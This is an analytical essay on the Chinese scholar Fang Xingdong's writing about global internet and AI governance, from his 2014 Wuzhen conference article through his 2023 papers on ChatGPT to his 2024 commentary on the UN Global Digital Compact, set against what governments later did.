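# Fang Xingdong on global AI governance and China's place in it

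## Fang's career and the 2014 newspaper argument about Wuzhen

Fang Xingdong (方兴东, born 1969) is a Chinese internet scholar and former entrepreneur who teaches at Zhejiang University. He writes about who should make the rules for digital technology, including, since 2023, generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request). He had already set out many of his views on the internet in a short newspaper article in November 2014, on the day a new Chinese conference on internet governance opened in Wuzhen, in Zhejiang province.

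Fang attacked Microsoft's dominance in his 1999 book, *Stand Up to Challenge Microsoft Hegemony*, and in later articles. In July 2002 he found that Sina.com and several other websites had taken some of these articles down. According to China Daily's *Chinese blogs ready to rumble amid expectations* (2005), he blamed commercial pressure and lost faith in the internet until a friend introduced him to blogging. He launched BlogChina, one of the country's first blogging sites, in August 2002, according to The China Story's *China’s Internet*.

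In 2007 he started the Oral History of the Internet, a project to film interviews with the people who built the network. By the end of 2019 his team had interviewed more than 500 of them, from over 50 countries and regions (Cheng, 2021, *Tracking the internet pioneers*). The project's aims include breaking the "Western-centred narrative" of internet history and supporting China's international communication strategy, according to the description in China Daily's *Oral History of the Internet Project in Global Perspective* (2024), which names Zhejiang University as the applicant.

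Fang also writes opinion pieces for Global Times (Huanqiu in Chinese), a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily. Three concern Wuzhen: *Internet Summit Ends Unipolar Internet Age* (2014), *世界互联网大会开启新历史征程* (2020), on the conference's "new historical journey", and *乌镇“第二个十年”的变与不变* (2024), on its second decade. He signed the 2014 piece only as founder of the China Internet Lab, his research firm. He signed the 2024 piece as director of the Wuzhen Institute for Digital Civilization, so by then he had a professional stake in the town whose conference he was praising.

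### Two ways of making rules for the internet

Under multilateral governance, states make the rules, usually through the United Nations or another intergovernmental body. In *系统性困境与方向选择*, a study of deadlock in cyberspace governance, Cai and Zhang (2023) give the UN's expert group and its open-ended working group on information security as examples. A permanent UN body for the same field held its first plenary in New York in July 2026, and China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) reported that China had sent it a position paper.

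In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, engineers and civil society share the work. The standard example is ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them. Governments sit on an advisory committee but do not make the final decisions.

Cyber sovereignty is the principle that each state has the right to govern the internet within its own territory. China's 2010 white paper on the internet asserted it, and the National Security Law of 2015 wrote it into statute, according to RTHK's *中國的“互聯網主權”論*. The fullest official definition comes in a paper for the UN working group, the Chinese government's *中方关于网络主权的立场*, which divides the principle into four rights:

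- independence, or choosing one's own model of regulation without interference
- equality, or taking part in international rule-making on the same footing as other states
- jurisdiction over networks, users and data at home, and over some conduct abroad
- defence against attack

Only the second of these directly concerns who writes the common rules. The Belfer Center's *Governing Cyberspace* nonetheless treats sovereignty and the multistakeholder model as the positions of two camps, with China and Russia in one and most liberal democracies in the other.

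Fang has a reputation as a supporter of cyber sovereignty, but it can't be based on the 2014 article, because the Chinese word for sovereignty (主权) never appears there. The word is also absent from the 2020 and 2024 pieces. The 2014 article does contain something close to the right of equality, but nothing about domestic jurisdiction.

### The first World Internet Conference

The three-day conference opened in Wuzhen on 19 November 2014 under the slogan 互联互通、共享共治, roughly "interconnection, shared use and shared governance". In 2020, Fang traced its origin to the circumstances of 2014, when the number of internet users had passed 3 billion, Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance were still fresh, and cybersecurity had reached the top of the agenda between Washington and Beijing. He described the conference's mission as making China's position understood and looking for a new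 global order for the network with the rest of the world. Shen (2021), in *我见证互联网大会走过的这8年*, also traces the conference to the shock of the Snowden affair.

Reports from the time are less flattering. Global Voices' *China Touts Local Ground Rules for the Global Internet* (2014) recorded that conference guests had temporary access to websites the government blocks, and that several speakers argued outsiders must accept China's confidence in its own regulations. A ChinaFile reading list includes a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" from the State Internet Information Office and a TechCrunch report, dated 20 November, on the attempt to have attendees ratify it. Asking guests to approve a text the host government had drafted fits poorly with the idea of shared rule-making.

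After the third Wuzhen conference, the Internet Governance Project, an American research group sympathetic to the multistakeholder model, saw the event as a vehicle for rule by governments. Its *Wuzhen promotes the Chinese Internet way* (2016) called the conference an attempt at the Communist Party's answer to the UN's multistakeholder forum. The group partly reconsidered a few weeks later in *A Second Look at the Wuzhen Summit* (2016), which discussed an essay by Xu Peixi, a professor in Beijing. Xu held that the conference had taken a multistakeholder turn and that its reputation for promoting intergovernmental rule was "only half true". Chinese academics therefore did not all interpret the event in the same way.

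The conference became an international organization on 12 July 2022, with headquarters in Beijing. The World Internet Conference lists its six founders as the mobile operators' association GSMA, China's internet registry, China's network emergency centre, Alibaba, Tencent and a research laboratory. Five of the six are Chinese, but none is a government ministry, so the organization is not a multilateral body, at least in form. It now works on AI as well, and it held a regional summit in Hong Kong in April 2026, according to China Daily.

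### The argument of the 2014 article

Fang opens by claiming that the conference marks the beginning of the end of the unipolar age of internet governance. He uses "unipolar" to mean an order in which the United States alone controls the rules. The published English translation is adequate but imprecise in some important places, so the account below follows the Chinese text.

Fang first credits the United States with leading the internet's innovation, rules and values for 45 years, and he calls the spirit of openness, sharing, freedom and equality the core of a new human civilization. He then accuses Washington of telling other governments, over the previous ten years, to stay out of internet governance while controlling it with an "invisible hand" of its own. He also says it tried to monopolize the making of rules and sacrificed other countries' security in pursuit of absolute security for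 itself. He names no programme or institution, though the last complaint is presumably about surveillance.

The first half of the charge has support from inside the technical community. In *Internet Governance*, a column on whether the multistakeholder era is ending, network researcher Huston (2025) recalls that governments were lectured for many years on how special the internet was and warned that ordinary national regulation would isolate any country that tried it.

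In the same passage Fang accuses Washington of replacing a 多元相关利益方机制, a mechanism of plural stakeholders belonging to more than 200 countries and regions, with a unipolar one. The translation has "multi-party system", which drops the word "stakeholder" and obscures that Fang is criticizing the United States in the vocabulary of the model it defended. He never uses the usual Chinese word for multilateral (多边) in the article, but he groups the stakeholders by country. The phrase could describe a UN assembly or a broader ICANN, because he doesn't say whether companies, engineers or civic groups would have seats of their own.

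Fang puts the number of internet users worldwide in November 2014 at 3 billion, with two thirds of them, about 2 billion, in developing countries. He puts the American share below 10%, or fewer than 300 million people, and the Chinese share above 20%, or more than 600 million. He expects 90% of the next 3 billion users to come from developing countries. If so, those countries would have 4.7 billion of 6 billion users, or 78%.

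The 2014 figures look sound. Zhejiang Online (2016) put the developing countries' share at 67%, and another Zhejiang Online article that year reported 710 million Chinese users out of some 3.2 billion worldwide, or 22%.

From these numbers Fang concludes that an American monopoly on rule-making is outdated. This follows only if authority over the rules ought to reflect the distribution of users, a premise he leaves unstated. Concluding that China as a state should have a larger role also requires the premise that governments speak for the users in their territory.

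Cai and Zhang, who do not discuss Fang, argue instead that China's 1.067 billion users make its market so attractive that the country gains bargaining power over the rules. They may well be right, but bargaining power doesn't make a claim to authority fair. Their figures also show a difficulty with basing authority on user numbers. China has about 19% of the 5.5 billion users they give for the world, slightly less than the share Fang gave for 2014. If authority depends on user numbers, the gains since then belong mostly to other developing countries.

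A defender of multistakeholder governance would object to treating the number of internet users in a country as a basis for its government's authority. Having 600 million people online does not entitle Beijing to speak for them, any more than Washington speaks for every American user. On this view, users, firms and engineers have standing of their own, and a government is one participant among several. The objection is especially strong where a government blocks sites that some of its users want to reach.

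Still, Fang's figures challenge the multistakeholder side. An open process favours people with the money, time and English to take part, and if most users live in poorer countries while most participants come from richer ones, formal openness is a weak defence. The model's supporters have doubts too. In a keynote printed as Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), the speaker asked whether, after almost 30 years of experience, "multistakeholder" was just a catchword or a real change in how governance works.

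Fang appeals both to user counts and to the interests of more than 200 countries and regions, and these two principles are in tension. Counting users gives China more than twice the weight of the United States, while counting states gives it the same weight as Iceland. Both principles weigh against an American monopoly, but they lead to different answers on nearly every other question. Fang's criticism of one country setting the rules alone requires only the premise that no state with under a tenth of the users should decide for the rest, not full acceptance of either principle. A supporter of ICANN could also accept that premise.

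Fang uses the fact that China has the most internet users in the world as part of his case, but he writes that China "will not seek" a dominant position over the internet's rules (不会谋求互联网规则的主导权). He argues that it should unite all countries, including the United States, break up the unipolar order and open an era of shared governance.

Fang renounces control over the rules, but this leaves room for China to convene the other countries, and he plainly wants it to. He adds that no source could be better for representing the interests of 200 countries than Chinese culture, which he describes with a phrase from the *Analects* of Confucius, 和而不同, "harmony without uniformity". The published translation, "peacefully individualistic", turns a statement about living with difference into one about individuals. Even in the better translation, a culture that supplies the model for everyone else has a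 kind of leadership, though a softer kind than Fang attributes to Washington.

China Daily published a stronger version in English. Li (2014), in *WIC beginning of end to US hegemony*, excerpted what is evidently the same text, crediting the website guancha.cn without naming Fang. The excerpt says China "will take the lead" in uniting all countries, a claim that does not appear in the Huanqiu text. It ends with a wish that technicians, and not only officials and businessmen, should get more chances to contribute. That would support a multistakeholder reading of Fang's "plural stakeholders", but the line is also missing from the Huanqiu text and cannot safely be attributed to him.

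### American control and the handover

In November 2014, the US government had a power over the internet that no other government had. ICANN managed the central registry of names and numbers, known as IANA, under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which also had to authorize changes to the root, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .cn. The charge that Washington controlled "the whole internet" therefore had a real basis, but it is too broad, because this power covered the naming system and gave Washington no general authority over what other countries allowed or banned online.

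Fang leaves out that in March 2014, eight months before his article, the US Commerce Department had announced that it would pass its oversight to the global multistakeholder community, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. In Shanghai Forum's *后移交时代的全球网络空间治理新模式* (2017), a speaker from China's internet registry said that a new body called PTI now performed the IANA functions, but that it was not yet clear how well the accountability arrangements would work or how the Chinese community could take part effectively.

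The omission weakens the article, because the United States had already promised to give up the clearest instance of its control. In 2014 the handover was still only a promise, so Fang had some reason to wait and see. Whether it later met his demand depends on what he meant by the ambiguous phrase about plural stakeholders. If he meant a mechanism open to many kinds of participant, he got a good part of it, but if he meant one in which 200 countries decide as countries, the American condition had ruled it out in advance.

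Some of the complaint still applied after the handover. ICANN is still a Californian corporation under American law, American organizations run most of the root servers, and ending the contract did not address surveillance. In November 2016, weeks after the transfer, Zhejiang Online still wrote that a superpower held the root servers and the network's key nodes. That claim is about where infrastructure is located and who operates it, so it needs a different argument from a claim about who has the legal right to approve changes.

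### The article as evidence

In his November 2014 opinion article, Fang opposed American dominance of internet rules, favoured some form of shared governance and denied that China would seek dominance itself. The article is good evidence of what he was willing to say in public at the time, but little evidence of whether anyone in government listened.

Publication in Global Times doesn't settle that. Hu Xijin, then the paper's editor, told Quartz in *Inside the Global Times, China’s hawkish, belligerent state tabloid* that it often prints what officials think but cannot say: "They can't speak willfully, but I can." Hu was talking about the paper, not its outside contributors, and even taken at face value, his remark describes ideas passing from officials to the paper.

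Others shared Fang's view. Shi Anbin of Tsinghua University appeared on state television on 8 December 2014, and the university's summary, *Professor SHI Anbin speaks on CCTV about the Global Internet Governance*, contains a similar argument about American dominance and developing countries and explicitly mentions "internet sovereignty". When several academics make much the same argument within a month, a later policy can't be traced to any one of them by resemblance alone. Better evidence would be an official who credited Fang, or a policy text that adopted wording he had used first. The 2014 article is unlikely to contain such wording, because its central slogan, including the phrase "shared governance", came from the conference.

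## The 2023 journal articles on ChatGPT

Fang co-wrote two journal articles on generative AI in 2023. In *ChatGPT革命的理性研判与中国对策* ("A rational assessment of the ChatGPT revolution and China's response"), published in the social science journal of Northwest Normal University, he and Zhong Xiangming discuss what kind of event ChatGPT was and what China should do about it. *ChatGPT的治理挑战与对策研究* ("The governance challenges of ChatGPT and responses to them"), in the communication journal 传媒观察, is about how to govern such a system. Zhong was its first author, Fang the second and Gu Yeye the third.

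Both articles are conceptual and report no experiment, so they can't show that their ideas are correct. They also present joint views, and a reader can't tell which author contributed which argument. The articles are therefore weaker evidence of Fang's own views than the newspaper article he signed alone in 2014.

### What kind of event ChatGPT was

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). The launch came as a shock in China and started the debate there. Commentators pointed out that their government had announced a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier, and asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China. Most of them could not officially use ChatGPT because OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China, as Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's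 upcoming alternative* notes, though some people found ways around the restriction.

Fang and Zhong approach the question with a model they call GGI-CHI. They apply it to general-purpose technology, the spread of innovations, open source and OpenAI's non-profit structure.

In *超越 ChatGPT*, a study of generative AI's opportunities and risks, Chen (2023) calls AI as a whole a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes many industries at once, as electricity did. Economists usually expect such a technology to be widely used, to keep improving and to prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Chen thinks generative AI has far more economic potential than older "analytical" AI, which mostly made predictions to help people decide.

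ChatGPT had already spread strikingly fast by early 2023. According to Chen, it had a million users after five days and more than 100 million in under two months. But the economic claim depends on people rebuilding businesses around ChatGPT, which is a much bigger step than signing up for a free website.

The term "open source" is harder to apply to ChatGPT. It describes software whose inner workings are published for others to use and change, and OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's. As for the non-profit structure, OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and in 2019 added a company that capped what investors could earn.

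Chen's list of well-known generative systems allows a rough check of whether a model built on these four subjects could have produced a different verdict. Google had PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Its subsidiary DeepMind had Gopher, with 280 billion, in December 2021. If being a general-purpose technology makes a system revolutionary, these two have about as good a claim as ChatGPT. Meta's OPT-175B and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion are more open than ChatGPT. ChatGPT really stands out only for how fast it spread and for its maker's unusual structure.

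Someone could have reached a different verdict only by giving openness a lot of weight or by insisting on seeing lasting changes in industry first. Nobody could have seen such changes within a few months. This sort of analysis risks starting from the winner and then finding that the winner's features explain its success.

In another Chinese article, *ChatGPT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) judged the system an incremental though disruptive step within OpenAI's own product line, and a breakthrough compared with competing products. They also credited OpenAI's mission, its flat project teams and its limited-return funding. This explanation has not held up as a general rule. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Chinese field of startups, university and non-profit laboratories and very large companies, and most of the leading models they profile come from commercial firms. An unusual structure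 may have helped OpenAI release such a system first, but later developers evidently didn't need one.

### The iPhone and Sputnik comparisons

Fang and Zhong call ChatGPT the "iPhone moment" of AI, a phrase that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had already used in a keynote in March 2023. With the iPhone, Apple combined existing technologies such as the mobile phone and the touchscreen in a product that ordinary people wanted and other companies could build on. The comparison fits ChatGPT fairly well. Google researchers had published the Transformer, the design underneath it, in 2017, and OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, but neither reached the general public the way ChatGPT did.

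However, the comparison is little help in predicting who will win. Apple kept the most profitable part of the smartphone market, while phones running Google's Android, many of them Chinese, sold in much larger numbers. A Chinese reader could therefore take an "iPhone moment" as a warning or as encouragement.

Fang and Zhong also raise the possibility that ChatGPT is a "Sputnik moment" for China. When the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in 1957, the United States responded by founding NASA and the research agency ARPA and by spending heavily on science education. ARPA later paid for the network that grew into the internet, whose pioneers Fang has spent years interviewing. Calling ChatGPT a Sputnik moment is therefore mainly a claim about how China will respond. Nobody can tell that from ChatGPT's release alone, so Fang and Zhong were right to present it only as a possibility.

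The investor Kai-Fu Lee had already used the phrase "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, for the victories of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the best human Go players shortly before Beijing issued its 2017 plan. If China had its Sputnik moment then, a second one six years later suggests either that the first mobilization fell short or that people make the comparison too readily. In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen reversed the comparison when he called R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, AI's Sputnik moment. Meinhardt and colleagues report that after R1's release, Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history as a result.

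### Global companies as the remedy

Fang and Zhong's main remedy is for Chinese firms to become global. This differs in emphasis from the 2014 article, where Fang's answer to American dominance was a new way of making rules. The remedy fits the iPhone comparison, since a company that sells only at home gives up most of the users, revenue and outside developers that made the iPhone's position strong.

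Going abroad helps if China's problem was a lack of international reach. But Zhang and colleagues described ChatGPT as an important link in a set of technologies that rivals could use to choke China off (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck"). If they are right, it is more urgent to make the missing inputs at home, above all chips. In an article discussed in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong go further and treat AI leadership as a tool the United States uses to maintain its hegemony. If so, Washington will try to stop Chinese AI companies from becoming global, and going abroad will be partly outside the companies' control.

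Chinese developers also face cumbersome obligations at home, according to CSIS, including technical standards meant to keep chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. A company that builds its product around those standards may find it harder to sell to people who don't share them.

In *China's AI Strategy*, Di nonetheless reaches a conclusion similar to Fang and Zhong's. Di argues that China must take its AI abroad to prevail, by offering developing countries cheap open-source systems and repeating the "price revolution" it achieved in manufacturing. Di's version is more specific about the customers and the method, and closer to what happened.

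### Who leads in late 2026

The two comparisons imply that the United States had taken the lead and that China might catch up. As of December 2026, the United States still has the strongest public models, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), an independent testing company, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The best Chinese models are some months behind.

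China leads in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Meinhardt and colleagues found the shift well under way a year earlier:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Score of the best open model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, 4 December 2025 | 1442 (GLM-4.6) | 1368 (gpt-oss-120b) |

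In that December 2025 ranking, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories placed above the best American open model. The best closed American models led the best Chinese ones so narrowly that the site listed them as tied. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings and that downloads are an imperfect measure of use. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Amazon was pitching its new open model as an American alternative to Chinese ones. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Amazon's model on two coding tests.

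This is a partial success for the 2023 remedy. Chinese models have become global, but that doesn't necessarily mean Chinese firms have. Someone in Brazil can run a Chinese model on a local server without paying or even telling its developer. Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether the companies can turn this popularity into lasting income. They also say state support played a substantial role, so the outcome isn't clean evidence for a company-led strategy.

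### The Collingridge dilemma

Zhong, Fang and Gu use the Collingridge dilemma to describe the difficulty of governing ChatGPT. Their subtitle, 智能传播的“科林格里奇困境”与突破路径, refers to ways out of the dilemma in "intelligent communication", meaning communication shaped by AI.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, set out the dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course but lacks information about the harm it will do. Later the harm is plain, but the government no longer has the power to change course easily. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the book's description of change at this later stage as "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

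The related "pacing problem" is that legislatures and courts work more slowly than engineers. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as an addition to the dilemma. The distinction matters because a government could make laws much faster and still not know what to put in them.

The dates for ChatGPT look like a textbook case:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
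- About 5 December 2022: it reaches a million users.
- Late January 2023: it passes 100 million users.
- 15 August 2023: China's interim measures on generative AI, its first binding rules written specifically for such services, take effect.

The rules came into force eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, and more than six months after it reached 100 million users. These dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because China already had binding rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-made media, which was defined to include question-and-answer dialogue. Chinese regulators had drafted those earlier rules before ChatGPT appeared, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023.

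The user numbers also come almost entirely from outside mainland China. For Beijing, the second half of the dilemma had hardly begun in August 2023, because ChatGPT had no official presence in its market. Collingridge was worried about a technology that had become, in words quoted by *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, "part of the whole economic and social fabric". A hundred million people trying a chatbot shows that it was popular but not that it was entrenched in this way, since most of them could easily have stopped the next day.

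Zhong, Fang and Gu published in the third issue of 2023, so they were writing in the dilemma's early phase. Other Chinese scholars produced long lists of risks at almost the same time. Chen's list covers unemployment, inequality, monopoly, intellectual property, security and privacy, ethics, and energy use. This suggests that the information problem is less about naming possible harms than about knowing how large they are and which to deal with first. For example, a well-known 2013 forecast found low-skilled jobs most at risk from automation, while the experts Chen cites in 2023 expected generative AI to threaten well-paid office workers. Both forecasts were about unemployment, but they call for quite different policies.

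### Do the ways out work?

According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable and favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. Any proposed way out, including those of Zhong, Fang and Gu, can therefore be judged by whether it helps people learn a technology's effects earlier or keeps the technology easy to change later. A proposal that merely calls for a better balance between innovation and control only restates the dilemma.

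*The Risks and Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Shen Fangjun of Zhejiang International Studies University, contains the most detailed proposals of any paper that cites the article by Zhong, Fang and Gu. It is easily mistaken for Fang's own work because it appeared in Zhejiang University's journal in May 2024 and has the dilemma in its title. Shen's reference list places the article second, after Collingridge's book, but this doesn't show that any particular proposal came from the article.

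Shen Fangjun wants new legislation, a national committee or bureau to review AI systems for safety, and a sequence of review before release, intervention during use and punishment afterwards. Review before release acts while change is still easy, but the reviewers lack information like everyone else and can test only for harms they have thought of. Punishment comes after the harm has happened, though the prospect of it may make developers more careful. Combining the two is sensible, but it accepts both halves of the dilemma and tries to limit the harm from each.

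Shen Fangjun argues that the dilemma is about values as well as knowledge, so the other main proposal is to build values such as fairness and harmony into a system's design. This could help with harms that follow from a designer's choices, but it does little about effects that no designer intended. Somebody also still has to decide whose idea of harmony the system follows. Shen Fangjun's answer includes socialist values, which would be awkward for a company trying to sell the same system worldwide.

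"Agile governance" (敏捷治理) comes closer to Collingridge's own answer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it the dominant framework among Chinese academics and traces the idea of matching regulatory tools to types of risk to Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and two co-authors. *ChatGPT类生成式人工智能监管的国际比较与借鉴* (He and Yang, 2023) compares the United States, the European Union and Japan, and also recommends graded regulation. Rules that officials can revise quickly let them act on new evidence, but this mainly solves the pacing problem. If hospitals and banks have come to depend on a system, it will still be expensive to replace, even if officials can amend the rules quickly.

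Chinese scholars still describe the problem as unsolved. Shen Wei (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, calls it a governance impasse, which AI makes worse because it is revised rapidly, its workings are opaque, it is used across many sectors, and its failures spread from one system to another.

The remedy proposed in Fang's article with Zhong makes the problem described in his article with Zhong and Gu harder to solve. A company that offers its model only through its own website can correct or withdraw it everywhere at once. But Chinese AI has gone global largely through downloads, and no developer or government can recall a model that thousands of people have copied onto their own machines. The more successful this form of expansion is, the sooner control becomes difficult.

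## Commentary and talks since 2023, compared with what governments did

In 2024 Fang returned to the question of who should make the common rules. *《全球数字契约》的历史回响* ("The historical resonance of the Global Digital Compact"; Fang and Zhong, 2024) appeared in Jinan University's social science journal. The members of the United Nations adopted the Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, including AI, on 22 September 2024.

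Fang had already discussed what China should do about AI governance in *AI治理,中国该如何积极有为* (Global Times, 2019). The article came out three and a half years before ChatGPT, so it can't show what he thinks of generative AI. But he wrote it alone, and it falls midway between the Wuzhen article and the Compact article, which helps to date the changes in his views. Both this article and the 2024 one, which he wrote with Zhong, give his views in his own words rather than in a reporter's paraphrase of a talk.

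| | 2014, on the internet | 2019, on AI | 2024, on the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The United States controls the rules | AI has no global governance mechanism | The internet has long lacked global mechanisms |
| Who should make the rules | "Plural stakeholders" from more than 200 countries and regions | International organizations, with China taking an active part | The UN, through both multilateral and multistakeholder governance |
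| China's role | Unite all countries without seeking dominance | Become an important force and supply public goods | Help shape the mechanisms and put its own principles into practice |
| China's own rules | Not discussed | Far from complete | "Essentially completed" |

### A different complaint

In 2014 Fang objected that one country controlled the rules. Ten years later, he and Zhong call the lack of global mechanisms one of the greatest risks to human development. These are different problems, since solving the first means breaking up a monopoly and solving the second means building the missing mechanisms. The two complaints can be connected, because the strongest country and its companies get their way by default if no common body governs. But that is a milder charge against Washington than the one Fang made in 2014.

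The United States has also become much less prominent in Fang's writing. He never mentions it in the 2019 piece, where he criticizes Chinese companies and the state of Chinese law. In the abstract of the 2024 article, he and Zhong refer to geopolitical tension and a fragmenting digital order without blaming anyone. The American handover of 2016 may be one reason. Tact may be another, since governments friendly to Washington can support a UN process more easily if nobody presents it as a revolt against the United States.

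### Who should make the rules

The 2014 article left it unclear whether the "plural stakeholders" were countries or many kinds of participant. Fang and Zhong are clearer, placing the Chinese words for multilateral (多边) and multistakeholder (多方) side by side. They want China to help shape mechanisms that combine the two. They also describe China as having always upheld an international system with the UN at its core.

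Wanting both multilateral and multistakeholder governance leaves open what happens when they conflict. Suppose most governments at the UN want developers to get a licence before releasing a powerful model, and most developers and engineers refuse. The governments could impose the licence under multilateral governance but not under multistakeholder governance. A combined system needs a rule for such conflicts, or a division of labour that makes them rare.

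The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, launched with 14 other Chinese institutions in 2024, makes a rough division of this kind. It treats intergovernmental processes as the "primary channel" and assigns technical standards and ethical norms to "multi-party mechanisms" such as the engineers' association IEEE and the standards body ISO. It also calls large technology companies the main players in making and implementing global AI rules, which suggests that much of the rule-making still happens outside intergovernmental processes.

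This report's first principle is respect for national sovereignty, but the word "sovereignty" appears in neither Fang's 2019 piece nor the 2024 abstract, so treating the report as his view would be a mistake.

Fang also isn't alone in pairing multilateral with multistakeholder governance. China IGF, the Chinese offshoot of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, asked for both kinds of cooperation on digital infrastructure in its submission to the consultation on the Compact. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already backed a larger voice for developing countries and discussions within the UN on a new international institution for AI. The 2024 article came too late to have inspired the Initiative, and Fang may not have drawn on the Initiative, since he had argued for shared governance since 2014.

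In 2023 Fang and Zhong wanted Chinese firms to become global, but in 2019 Fang had written that firms were moving ahead quickly without representative industry associations or effective common standards, and that some were among the worst abusers of personal data. He wanted quick public supervision and penalties, stronger industry bodies, and a larger role for independent experts, especially foreign ones. He called this a multistakeholder mechanism (多利益相关方治理机制).

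That proposal was for supervising AI inside China, and it was fairly bold for a nationalist newspaper. It leaves open whether he would give foreign companies or civic groups a vote on global rules. China did part of what he proposed when it made its 2023 rules for generative AI services, letting outsiders comment while officials made the decisions. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft for comment in April and relaxed several requirements before it and six other departments issued the final text in July.

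### What the Compact gave the United Nations

Fang and Zhong call the Compact arguably the most important watershed in the history of internet governance and a milestone in the UN's formal return to the field. Their article appeared in the journal's eighth issue of 2024, so unless that issue came out late, they were predicting the Compact's importance before UN members had adopted it.

The forecast has been fairly accurate on AI. The Compact gave the UN a mandate to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and *Global AI Governance* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, March 2026) reported that the UN had established both. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, whereas the earlier AI summits and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, left most governments out.

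But neither institution makes binding rules, and the UN still has no power to impose global rules on AI. The panel's scientists assess evidence but don't prescribe policy, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion.

The forecast looks weaker for the internet itself. The UN had remained involved, holding a World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005 and an Internet Governance Forum every year since 2006. It lacked the authority to make decisions, and the Compact did not grant it any. The Compact reaffirmed that internet governance should remain multistakeholder, which left ICANN's role unchanged. On the subject of Fang's 2014 complaint, the Compact mostly confirmed the existing arrangement, although he and Zhong had welcomed it as a watershed.

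American policy is a bigger obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In 2014 Fang wanted China to unite all countries, including the United States. A UN process without American support can still help everyone else, but it would have little power over the companies with the strongest models.

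The two governments may find it easier to deal with each other directly. Pekingnology noted reports of plans for their first dedicated talks on AI safety since President Trump returned to office. Such talks could reduce the risk of an accident or misunderstanding. They would also exclude the other 190 or so countries, and Fang objected in 2014 to rules made without those countries.

### Developing countries

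Fang's argument for giving developing countries more say has changed too. In 2014 he based it on the number of internet users, a measure that favoured China. In 2024 he and Zhong started from who lacks access, stressing the digital divide, the newer "AI divide" (智能鸿沟) and the idea of a global digital commons.

The new argument improves on the old one because it strengthens the once-weak claim of countries with few internet users, by treating their lack of users as part of the problem. The Shanghai academy's report describes the same imbalance in more detail: most developing countries have no leading AI company, care more about building up their own capacity, and have little influence over the rules.

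However, the new argument is less useful to China, because a country with some of the world's best open models and several of its largest technology companies isn't on the poor side of an AI divide. The academy's report reflects this, perhaps unintentionally, by giving China its own paragraph, before the United States and the EU, and then naming Kenya, Egypt and Kazakhstan as examples of developing countries taking action. China can still help such countries, and they may welcome it, but it can't claim to speak for them on the ground that it shares their position in AI.

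### From "far from complete" to "essentially completed"

Fang's published views have changed most sharply on China's regulation. In 2019 he wrote that one of the great lessons of the Chinese internet's first 25 years was to develop first and govern later (先发展后治理). Officials let companies experiment, waited for problems to pile up and then ran a campaign to fix them. He thought this had worked well for the internet but would be dangerous for AI, because companies and governments were about to apply it very quickly to the personal data of very large numbers of people.

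He described three lines of defence, all of which he considered weak: law, shared governance and industry self-regulation. He asked for a dedicated law on personal information, a suitable government department to take charge, clear red lines and more transparent algorithms. He also wanted officials to deal with older problems that AI might make worse, such as biased search engines and weak antitrust enforcement.

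His worries about privacy had limits. In the same piece, he praises an airport's face recognition system for catching a suspect in a notorious murder case, and looks forward to a personal credit system that would make society easier to manage. He mentions government uses of personal data among the applications that need proper law, but the abuses he describes are by companies. Someone who considers state surveillance the main danger would say he left out the technology's most powerful user, the state.

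In 2024 Fang and Zhong wrote that China had "essentially completed" its domestic system of digital governance over the previous decade. The Personal Information Protection Law, which Fang had called for, took effect in November 2021, and rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. According to the Shanghai academy's report, the 2023 measures on generative AI were the world's first legislation on the subject. They came while the industry was still young, which fits Fang's advice to govern and develop at the same time.

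Industry self-regulation moved more slowly. The academy's report mentions 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on testing and security made in May 2024. Only one of them, Zhipu AI, was from mainland China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made similar commitments through a national industry alliance. The third line of defence was therefore still taking shape when Fang and Zhong declared the system nearly finished.

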